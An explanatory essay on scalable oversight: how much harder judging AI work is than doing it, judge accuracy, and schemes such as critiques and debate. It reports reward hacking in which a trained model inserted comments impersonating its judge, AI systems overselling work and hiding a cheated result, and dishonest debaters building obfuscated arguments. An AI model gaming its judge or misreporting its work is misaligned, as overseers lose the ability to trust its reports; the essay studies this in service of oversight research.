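# Kinds of AI work where judging the result may be as hard as producing it

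## What it means for judging to be as hard as doing

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people find hard to evaluate. It is needed because of how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. This works as long as the ratings reflect quality. Jan Leike, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, said in his 2023 workshop talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that he expected the method to start failing at some point, because AI systems keep taking on harder tasks while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with them. Many of the proposed remedies assume that judging a piece of work takes a person less effort than doing it. Leike called this a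 general principle and gave the examples that it is easier to see who is winning a match than to play well, and easier to choose a smartphone than to build one.

The principle has exceptions, though, and Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples on both sides. Solving a sudoku takes a long time because the solver has to try many candidates against many constraints, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid by reading along its rows, columns and boxes. The obvious way to check the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, is to add them again, which takes as long as adding them the first time. A new diet takes one line to propose (Wei's example is "Eat only bison and broccoli") but years to check, because many people have to follow it before the results are known.

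The doer is whoever produces a piece of work, and the judge is whoever decides how good it is. Either can be a person or an AI system. The gap is how much less effort it takes to judge a piece of work, to a stated reliability, than to produce one as good. The sudoku has a wide gap and the 900-digit sum has none. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) opens with an example of a very wide gap, in which someone multiplies two 1000-digit primes and asks for the primes back. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second, and the security of the internet depends on this difference.

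The words "to a stated reliability" are there because quick judging is often less thorough. Peer reviewers spend far less time on a paper than its authors did, and they miss errors. If reviewers had to catch every error, most of that difference in time might disappear.

Proposing a diet can take a minute and judging whether it works can take years, but the proposer is that quick only because they don't know whether the diet works either. A proposer who had to give solid grounds for believing in the diet would also need to run a trial, and the judge could then read the trial instead of repeating it. So how hard judging is compared with doing depends a good deal on whether the doer supplies evidence with the answer.

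The gap also depends on who the judge is. *benchmarking real work*, a proposal for turning engineers' finished jobs into tests for AI systems, expects judging to cost under 5% of what it costs to make the task. Nobody has measured that figure, and it assumes the judge is the engineer who has just done the job and so has already put in the full effort of doing it.

### What makes a task easy to check

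Preparation can make judging easier relative to doing. Wei's examples are an answer key, which reduces checking a competition maths answer to a comparison, and a set of test cases with ample coverage, which spares the judge from reading code line by line. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. If the request is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous ones settles many answers, but an obscure name still has to be looked up. The preparation itself also takes work. Somebody had to solve the maths problem to write the key, and the key saves work because it is used many times. A question that nobody has answered yet has no key.

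Wei's main interest is in what AI systems can learn. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are.
- Fast to verify: checking a given solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalable to verify: a judge can check many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
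- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are, where a plain right or wrong would say less.

One of Wei's examples is the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of unit size. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems of this kind by generating candidate solutions, scoring them and repeatedly improving on them, which Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check. Any candidate is quick to measure, and a smaller hexagon is simply better, so the problem has all five properties. The diet question falls short on most of them. Even if everyone agreed on what counts as healthy, each trial would take years, and the result would be noisy because people stray from diets and differ in many other ways.

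Wei concludes from this that the easier a task's results are to check, the more easily AI can learn to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He calls this the "verifier's law". It works through reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Anyone who can check solutions can supply the scores, and if checking is quick and accurate, training can take many steps with a clear signal at each one.

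"Law" is too strong a word. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the easy-to-verify benchmarks that people have proposed, but he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore consists mostly of easy-to-verify tasks and provides little evidence about the rest. *benchmarking real work* argues that, because hard-to-grade tasks rarely make it into benchmarks, scores probably overstate what AI systems can do in long software projects, which contain many such tasks.

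There is also some weaker evidence from tasks that are hard to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay, describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger tasks and tasks that a program cannot easily check. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with the verifier's law.

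A task can have most of Wei's properties and still be as hard to judge as to do. The 900-digit sum does well on most of Wei's list because a computer adds such numbers instantly, but checking the sum takes as much work as doing it. This is harmless as long as the judge can redo the work. It becomes a problem when the doer is more capable than the judge, because the judge can then no longer redo it.

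### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy that Leike proposed in 2024. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria that experts agree on. It is harder to specify what makes an output good for fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, and reasonable experts may disagree.

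Whether a task is crisp or fuzzy doesn't determine whether judging it is easier than doing it. Nobody can write down a complete rule for what a bus looks like, so recognising one in a picture is a fuzzy task, yet people judge the answer correctly at a glance. Bowkis and colleagues say the same of much ordinary writing, where human feedback is reliable enough to train on. The question of whether a parliament will pass a certain bill by December has clear criteria, but nobody can check the answer in June. *benchmarking real work* calls a task fuzzy if its goal is unclear or if its goal is clear but hard to check. It is better to keep these two problems apart, since discussion can sometimes clarify a goal but can't supply an unavailable answer.

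Bowkis and colleagues define a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task as a fuzzy task on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Asking more judges and averaging their verdicts removes much of the error when it is random, but when the error is systematic and the judges all lean the same way, it only makes everyone more confident in the same mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues give the historical example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light waves travel. Most of the field accepted it until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced physicists to give it up. The belief had looked reasonable to nearly every competent judge at once, because they knew of no other wave that travelled without a medium. Bowkis and colleagues note that correction by experiment works well in fields where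 hypotheses are easy to test, such as physics, and less well where they are not, such as psychology.

Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2025) that his colleagues at Anthropic had made little progress in training AI systems on hard fuzzy tasks, despite devoting a good part of the year's scalable oversight research to them. They did not really know why. Their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had correct answers don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so their techniques had nothing to improve.

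How much this matters depends on whether the fuzzy part of a job can be separated from the rest. Leike thought it largely could, because decisions of research taste took up only a small fraction of his team's time, and AI systems could make up for poor taste by trying many things and filtering the results. A reader replying to the essay objected that nobody can find the fuzzy part to check it. An AI system writing a new code base makes dozens of small judgement calls about how to structure the code, what to plot and which patterns to flag as interesting. Bowkis and colleagues say the same of automated red teaming (using AI to provoke bad behaviour from another AI), which seems clear-cut but still requires someone to decide which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript. The objection seems right for research but weaker for a job like the hexagon problem, where the result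 can be measured at the end despite questionable choices along the way.

### Refuting and certifying

Judging a piece of work can mean refuting it, by showing one specific fault, or certifying it, by showing that it has no serious fault. One may take far more effort than the other. Both are easy for a sudoku, because a fault can only be in one of 27 places: nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes.

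In a large program, confirming a reported bug is easier than confirming that there are no bugs. Leike gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. People are not good at finding all the bugs in code, but if a second model identifies a line and an input on which that line does the wrong thing, a person can check it. No single line and input can show that the code has no bugs, because that claim covers every line and every input.

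Computer science has an extreme example. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, since a few lines without loops will do, but no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. A judge can work around this by sending back a program that is too hard to follow and asking for one that clearly stops, or for a proof that it does. But the judge will then turn away good work that the doer can't make clear, and this policy does not protect against faults in work that only looks clear.

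Repeated refutation can amount to a certificate if the critic is good enough. Suppose an AI critic reports a bug, a programmer fixes it, and they repeat this until the critic has nothing more to report. The code is now free of the bugs that this critic can find. If the critic would have found any serious bug, that is as good as a certificate. Leike likewise says that with an assistant that was perfect at finding bugs, evaluation would again be easier than generation. With a lesser critic, the judge can't tell from its silence alone whether the code is good or the search was poor. Many oversight schemes (procedures for training or checking an AI system on work that its overseers find hard to judge) are attempts to get from easy refutation to something near a certificate.

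The judge doesn't always need a certificate that the work is correct. Auditors miss a good deal of fraud, but a fair chance of being caught still deters people. A certificate becomes necessary when a single missed fault would be a disaster, or when a capable doer has reason to look for the faults that the judge misses.

Refuting a claim can take more work than making it. Wei cites Brandolini's law, the adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it, and notes that checking every statement in an essay might take longer than writing it.

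### What can be missing

When judging a result is as hard as producing it, or harder, we can usually name what the judge lacks. Often it is knowledge of the outcome, because the event that would settle the matter hasn't happened yet. This is true of a forecast, a thirty-year plan and the bison diet. The judge can still ask whether the reasoning looks sound.

In other cases waiting doesn't help, because someone must first build something or carry out a project to get the answer, as with a new type of reactor or a research proposal. Bowkis and colleagues describe a harder case with advanced AI systems, where deploying them in settings where they could do serious harm would show whether they are safe, but is too dangerous to try.

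A judge may also have to notice that something is missing. Every sentence in a summary of a drug trial can be true even if the summary leaves out the patients who dropped out. Checking each sentence won't reveal the omission. To notice it, the judge has to know what the summary should include.

The value of some work depends on how an opponent responds. Leike pointed out that chess is easy to evaluate because one can see who won, which is true of a finished game. But how good a move is in the middle of a game depends on the best reply to it, which the opponent may see and the judge may not. Software security is similar, because the attacker picks the weak point after the designer has finished.

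Finally, people may disagree about the standard itself. Two people can agree on everything a new road will do, including the minutes saved and the houses lost, and still disagree about whether to build it. Real work often lacks several of these things at once, as economic policy does. Leike doubted that anyone has a good system for telling which policy is good. The effects take years, other causes obscure them, and people want different things from an economy.

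People disagree about how common such work is. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth guesses that this disagreement is the main difference between his expectations about AI and those of Paul Christiano, a fellow alignment researcher. Wentworth understands Christiano to believe that checking a solution is generally easy.

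## How to estimate the gap between judging and doing

Wentworth and Christiano disagree about work in general, but anyone who deals with one particular kind of work can measure its gap, at least roughly. The procedure has five steps:

1. Decide how good the work has to be, and how often the judge may be wrong about it.
2. Time the doing and the judging.
3. Compare the judge's verdicts with the truth, or with a verdict that deserves more trust.
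4. Let several judges assess the same work separately, and measure how often they agree.
5. Ask whether anyone is training the doer on the verdicts.

The quality has to come first because a hasty judge makes any gap look wider than it is.

### Timing both sides

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of office work, collected 1,320 tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. Other professionals compared AI systems' attempts with human ones without being told which was which. On the 220 published tasks, doing the job took 404 minutes on average and judging an attempt took 109. At typical wages, doing the job cost $361 and judging an attempt cost $86, or about a quarter as much.

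The real gap may be narrower or wider than this, because professionals reported how long the work took them, while software recorded the judging times. The judges could also compare the AI's version with a professional's finished version of the same job, which a supervisor usually can't do.

Even with a gap of this size, judging uses up much of what AI could save. Suppose a professional lets an AI system try a task, reviews the result, and does the job personally if the result isn't good enough. If the AI succeeds with probability w, the expected time is

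(AI's time) + (review time) + (1 − w) × (time to do the job)

The AI's time is negligible here, so the attempt saves time only if w is greater than 109/404, or about 27%. Patwardhan and colleagues counted a success whenever the judge preferred the AI's version to the professional's. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, so trying it first made the professional slower than working alone. GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time and produced its attempts about 90 times faster than a person, but a professional using it finished only 1.12 times faster. The calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right and leaves out the harm from a disastrous mistake that gets through.

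Longer work can also take a long time to judge. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. In early trials an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, though their cost estimate assumes 12. For comparison, they recruited people with or working towards PhDs in machine learning, whose best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work. If grading takes 12 hours, it takes a quarter as long as those attempts. If it takes 40, it takes almost as long as doing the work, at least for work of that quality. A complete reproduction would take much longer than 48 hours, so the gap for finished work is probably wider.

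The graders also relied on a lot of preparation. Starace and colleagues broke the 20 papers down into 8,316 requirements, each small enough that an expert who knew the paper could check it in under 15 minutes. Writing the list for one paper took several weeks and help from one of the paper's authors. For a single attempt, that could easily take more effort than doing the work. As with an answer key, the effort is worthwhile when the list is used to grade many attempts.

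### Comparing verdicts with the truth

The next step is to find out how often the judge's verdicts are right. The best test is to compare them with the outcome, where there is one. If the outcome is years away, a tester can compare them with the verdicts of a panel that takes ten times as long as the judge, or plant known faults in good work and count how many the judge finds.

Starace and colleagues tested an AI judge by comparing its grades with human grades on whether an attempt met each requirement. The version they chose reached an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.49. It cost about $66 per attempt, against an estimated $1,200 for a person. But they treated the human grades as correct, so if a person had graded an item wrongly, a correct grade from the AI judge counted as an error.

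It helps to count how often a judge accepts bad work separately from how often they reject good work. If nine in ten attempts are good, a judge who approves everything is right 90% of the time but catches no bad work.

Many judges give scores instead of a yes or no. The natural measure of such a judge is the correlation, r, between the scores and the true quality of the work. When the quality becomes known only after the scoring, this correlation is called the judge's predictive validity. An r of 1 means the scores rank the work perfectly, and an r of 0 means they are unrelated to quality.

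### What a judge's accuracy is worth

Correlations are hard to interpret on their own, but it is easy to work out what a judge with a given r is good for. Suppose the judge scores several candidates and picks the one with the highest score. The selection gain is how much better this pick is, on average, than a candidate picked at random:

selection gain = r × m × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among the candidates, and m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), where n is the number of candidates. For ten candidates, m is 1.54.

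The formula comes from measuring each score in standard deviations from the average. On this scale, the highest of n scores is expected to be m above average. Part of a high score is luck, so a candidate that scores m has an expected quality only r × m standard deviations above average. Multiplying by σ converts this to units of quality.

| Candidates | m | Gain if r = 0.8 | Gain if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
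| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45σ | 0.06σ |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.93σ | 0.12σ |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23σ | 0.15σ |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01σ | 0.25σ |

With r = 0.8, the candidate a judge picks from ten is on average as good as one that beats about 89% of all candidates. With r = 0.1, the figure is about 56%, barely better than picking at random. Adding candidates does little to make up for a poor judge: with r = 0.1, a judge would need well over 100,000 candidates to gain as much as a judge with r = 0.8 gains by choosing between two. So it matters a good deal whether r is closer to 0.8 or 0.1 for, say, reviewers of research proposals.

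Choosing the best of several attempts also takes time, because somebody has to judge each one. At GDPval's average times, judging three attempts takes about five and a half hours, and judging four takes longer than doing the job. Later attempts are probably faster to judge, since the judge already knows the task, but a person who wants the best of ten may still spend more time judging than the job would take.

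The formula assumes that quality and scores together follow a normal distribution, and that the judge is as accurate about the best candidates as about the rest. Under these assumptions, more candidates always help, if only slightly, but this may not hold if a few pieces of work fool the judge completely. Ten candidates will probably include none of these, while ten million may include several. These will have the highest scores, so the judge will pick one of them and the gain can fall back towards zero.

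### When every attempt is bad

The formula also contains σ, the spread in quality among the candidates. If all the candidates are equally bad, even a perfect judge gains nothing by choosing among them. You also can't learn how good a judge is by testing it on such candidates, because there are no differences in quality to detect.

In 2026 a researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to write code that reproduces a 2018 experiment on debate, an oversight scheme in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a judge decides who is right. Each model had three attempts. The judge in the experiment is a small neural network that sees only six pixels of a handwritten digit. One debater argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they take turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each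 attempt met.

The number of requirements met rose from GPT-3.5 onwards, even though almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed to reproduce the experiment. Pass-or-fail results alone made the ability seem to arrive all at once. The same 14 requirements easily separated better attempts from worse ones in later models, but GPT-3's attempts were so confused that a judge would have had almost nothing to compare. Someone looking at them at the time might well have concluded that nobody could score this kind of task automatically.

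So a test of a judge should include work of clearly different quality, and if a task seems impossible to judge, it is worth checking whether the attempts are simply too poor. The researcher suspects that something similar may be happening with research ideas, and that AI systems could be improving long before any of their ideas is good enough to use. That is a guess from one task, which was unusually convenient because the experiment was already published. Anyone could list what a correct version must contain, which isn't possible for an idea no one has tried.

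The attempts by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly correct but contained small errors. One was a missing minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the liar help the honest debater, so the program no longer tested debate. A judge who skimmed the code could easily have passed it.

### Agreement between judges

When there is no known right answer, people usually ask several judges and check whether they agree. In GDPval, two professionals who judged the same attempt agreed 70.8% of the time, counting half when only one of them called a tie. Two judges guessing at random between two options would agree half the time. Assuming that each comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties and that the judges make mistakes independently, 70.8% agreement means that each is right about 82% of the time, since 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 is about 0.705.

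This estimate assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If the judges share a taste for tidy formatting, they will agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain. Shared errors also inflate the correlation between judges' scores. If two equally good judges' scores correlate at 0.64 and their errors are independent, each judge's correlation with true quality, r, is √0.64, or 0.8. If they share some errors, r is lower. Agreement therefore gives a ceiling on how good the judges are. Low agreement shows that a single judge isn't reliable or that the judges want different things, but high agreement is much weaker evidence that the judges are accurate.

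Agreement also depends on which model's work is being judged. Patwardhan and colleagues found that it was highest for weaker models, whose attempts were easier to tell apart from a professional's. Their automated judge, built from GPT-5, agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time overall, but less often on attempts by capable OpenAI models. Other researchers have found that AI judges tend to favour their own output. An estimate of agreement based on last year's models may therefore be too high for this year's.

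### Which judges can learn to be good

Sometimes there is neither an outcome nor a panel, and a judge can offer only experience. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting that experience. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the judge must have had a real chance to learn those cues through practice and clear feedback. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who make good decisions quickly, such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had spent much of his showing how often intuition goes wrong. To their own surprise, they mostly agreed.

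Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. They could learn to do this because sick babies show signs, and the nurses saw many babies and soon found out which ones were infected. Interviewers later drew out the signs the nurses relied on, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature, and used them to train new nurses.

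As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman judged which candidates would make good officers. He felt that he got to know each of them and could tell how they would do. Results from officer school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he stayed just as confident in each new case. He called this the illusion of validity, and it led him and Klein to conclude that a judge's own sense of certainty isn't a reliable sign of accuracy.

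Of the two conditions, feedback is easier to supply than reliable cues. An organisation can keep records and show judges how their choices turned out, which recruiters and admissions officers usually never see, as *Expertise*, a chapter on decision-making in companies, points out. But if the environment offers no reliable cues, feedback won't help. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* says that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. A task can be predictable even when single outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but good play still wins more often over a year, so players can learn from their results.

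Judges can also be inconsistent, and this is easier to fix. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg, who asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula for each clinician that predicted their verdicts from the test's 11 scales. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula captured only the clinician's own habits, but applied them the same way every time. A simple test for inconsistency is to give a judge the same work twice, some weeks apart.

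### Stronger doers are harder to judge

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a "generation–verification gap" as the average quality of a model's answers after a judge has filtered them, minus the average quality before. Despite its name, the gap measures a gain in quality, not a saving of effort, so it is closer to the selection gain. In the paper's example, a model answers a question about babysitting wages five times and gets it right three times (60%). The judge accepts three of the answers, two of which are right (66.7%), so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

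They then paired judges and doers of different sizes on school maths problems. When the largest of four Qwen models was the judge, filtering raised the smallest model's accuracy by about 25 points but the judge's own accuracy by only 2.4. When the smallest model judged the largest one's answers, filtering lowered accuracy by about 4 points. The gains differ partly because a strong model already gets most answers right, which leaves little to improve.

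The effect of filtering also depended on the task. On trivia questions, it added less than one point for every model tested, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact when answering doesn't know it when checking either. Sudokus are much easier to check than to solve, but that helps only a model that can carry out the check. On small sudokus, only the largest models gained anything, and the largest Qwen-2 model gained 17 points from a starting accuracy of 9%.

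Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, examined how a doer's strength changes the errors it makes. They used 15 models as doers and judges and measured how often each judge rejected a wrong answer. On maths problems, one 72-billion-parameter model rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak doer and only 17% of those from a strong one. The comparison covered only problems that every doer sometimes got wrong, so the difference doesn't come simply from weak models failing on easier questions. The weak model's wrong solutions often contradicted themselves. The strong model tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so its wrong solutions read like correct ones.

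Judges were much better at accepting right answers, except on hard problems, where they often rejected them. Zhou and colleagues suggest this happened because the judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare solutions, so when a judge's own solution was wrong, the doer's correct one looked like an error. A judge who works this way saves no effort, and on the problems where help is most needed, the verdict is only as good as the judge's own answer.

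These problems all had known answers, and the models are far weaker than today's best, so the exact percentages won't carry over. The direction probably will, because a more capable doer makes fewer obvious mistakes. If so, whenever the doer improves, the test has to be repeated on its new work to update the estimate of r.

### When the doer learns from the verdicts

So far the doer has been trying to do good work and sometimes failing. That changes once a developer trains the doer on the judge's verdicts. Each score is partly quality and partly the judge's error, and training rewards both. Training therefore doesn't remove the faults that the judge misses. This optimisation pressure breaks the selection formula, because r was measured before training, on a kind of work that the doer no longer produces.

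Song and colleagues saw a mild version of this without any training. They ran knock-out tournaments in which a judge compared answers in pairs and the winners advanced. The improvement generally shrank from round to round, which they attributed to the judge's errors, since wrong answers that survive several rounds are likely to be ones the judge can't recognise as wrong. When they trained models on the models' own filtered answers, the gain from filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models also produced a narrower range of answers, possibly because they had dropped rare correct ones that they couldn't recognise as correct.

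These models had no particular reason to deceive the judge. Starace and colleagues leave open whether an agent could deliberately make its work look better than it is on their tests, and they suggest testing judges on attempts written to fool them. Others have found that models learn to exploit weak judges. A developer who trains on a judge's verdicts therefore needs a second, more careful judge whose verdicts are never used in training, and should compare the two judges again on fresh work after training. If the everyday judge's scores have gone up and the careful judge's have not, the model has learned to exploit the everyday judge's mistakes.

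## What each oversight scheme needs from its judge

A second, more careful judge can't help with work that nobody judges well. For such work, researchers have proposed schemes that help the judge or ask the judge an easier question. Each scheme needs something different from its judge, so one may work where another fails.

### Human ratings

The developer shows people pairs of outputs and asks which is better. People can't rate millions of outputs, so the developer trains a reward model to predict their ratings, then trains the doer on the reward model's scores. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip. Hardly anyone could work out the signals to send to each joint, but people can judge how good an attempt was by watching it.

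Oversight by ratings works when the judge can rank finished work without bias. If raters tend to prefer long answers, the reward model learns to score long answers highly, and the model being trained writes longer answers whether or not they are better.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Wen and colleagues that training on human ratings can lead a model to write answers that convince people but contain factual errors. It reports a similar result with an AI judge. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite deciding whether each final answer was right. They knew the right answers but used them only to track progress. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. Without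 the right answers, a developer would have seen only the rising reward. The model had learned to put comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or another reviewer, and by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Meanwhile the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In an April 2026 Redwood Research essay on AI systems that oversell their work, Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training. He also found that AI reviewers are easy to fool. In one case, he had a model merge several attempts at a task and describe how they differed. It didn't mention that one attempt had got its high score by blatant cheating, though it confirmed this at once when he asked. Reviewers' verdicts could correlate poorly with real progress, partly because runs that cheated got less done but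 looked better.

This rests mostly on Greenblatt's own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on tasks that are longer and harder to check than most people's, and he is guessing about the cause. He gave about a 70% chance that these particular problems would shrink greatly within a year. But he thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work isn't much easier than doing it.

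### AI-written critiques

In a critique scheme, a second model reads the work and points out possible faults, and the judge looks into them before giving a verdict. The judge must be able to check whether each fault is real, but doesn't have to find the faults.

In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, people who saw AI-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than they found unaided, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). Recchia and colleagues add that these tasks were fairly simple, and that most later studies of oversight count only whether the judge's verdict was right. A judge who rejects a bad proof because of a mistake that isn't there is counted as correct in such a study, but might well reject a good proof for the same reason.

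*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey about AI-written reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, but thought they were more likely to overemphasize minor issues. 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught. The survey measured opinions, which may not match how many real errors the reviews caught.

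In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) directly measured how accurately a weaker model judged a strong model's solutions to programming problems or abstract grid puzzles. The baseline was consultancy, in which the strong model argues for its solution and nobody argues back. Adding a critic raised the judge's score, which gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Where a critic helped, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as it did without one.

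In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and once the judge had a critique to read, it did much less checking and summarised the critique as if it were testimony. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. A developer can test in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks its claims, but only on tasks with known answers.

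People also judge better when they have something to check than when they have a bare verdict they can only accept or ignore. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared ways of helping human raters judge whether statements were factually correct. Raters given search and evidence were 73.3% accurate, significantly better than those given the AI's verdict and confidence, and also better than those given a debate.

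### Debate

In debate, two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge might be sure of Bali, then of Alaska, then of Bali again, so the debate should stop only when neither side can change the judge's mind. The scheme relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting.

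Debate needs disputes that narrow to a point the judge can settle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a debate over a large change to a program. The critic alleges that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The author of the change traces through the function, the critic disputes a single call to a software library, and the dispute comes down to which version of the library the live system uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. An argument about whether a novel is good may only widen, without reaching a point the judge can settle.

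*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the AI systems cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simple points that the judge can verify. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. Settling these points correctly may still not be enough, because a debater can choose how to frame true evidence. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines this problem.

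### How far a debate can stretch a judge

Irving and colleagues support debate with an analogy from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory that they take. Replace the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. H reads a question q and some statements, and returns true or false. Working alone, H can settle the problems in the class P. If a powerful system proposes an answer x for H to check, H can settle NP, the class of problems whose answers are quick to check but may be hard to find. Human ratings correspond to this level. Debate adds an opponent who looks for the most damaging reply y, so the proposer can win if

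∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

that is, if there is an answer x that H still accepts after every possible reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew how to write every such problem as a formula of this kind.

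Suppose two debaters are asked how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion). One debater gives a total and says how many are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way. After 40 rounds a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done some arithmetic and one primality check instead of about a trillion.

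The theorem assumes that the debaters can do unlimited computation. Here the opponent has to know which half is wrong, which may mean counting the primes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who takes exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out their whole argument in a form a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument can be too long to produce even when the AI's own computation is short.

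### Arguments with no findable fault

If debaters explore only part of a long argument, they may miss a mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debates between people and found that a dishonest debater can often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration of an obfuscated argument uses RSA-2048, a huge number known to be a product of smaller primes that nobody has found. The dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without narrowing down where the factors are, and repeating this would amount to factoring the number. They don't think this example would defeat a real debate, since an honest debater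 might persuade the judge that factoring is unusually hard. They were more worried about physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they studied and saw no easy way to tell them from honest ones.

A dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument by picking a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then argues for that claim in the same way, and repeats this for many rounds. Together, the resulting claims can support nearly any conclusion. Some are almost certainly false, but even the debater doesn't know which. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks 50 at random has about a 5% chance of finding an error.

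Honest arguments can look just as bad as dishonest ones. Two honest arguments about the physics questions each had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument laid out, and a mistake in any of many steps could have undermined the whole argument. The judge therefore sees a long argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says it contains a mistake but can't point to it.

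In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the prover breaks an argument into claims, and the estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The burden is then on the prover to pick a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the argument is obfuscated, the estimator can give many of the claims low probabilities, and the prover loses because it can't show that any particular probability is unreasonable.

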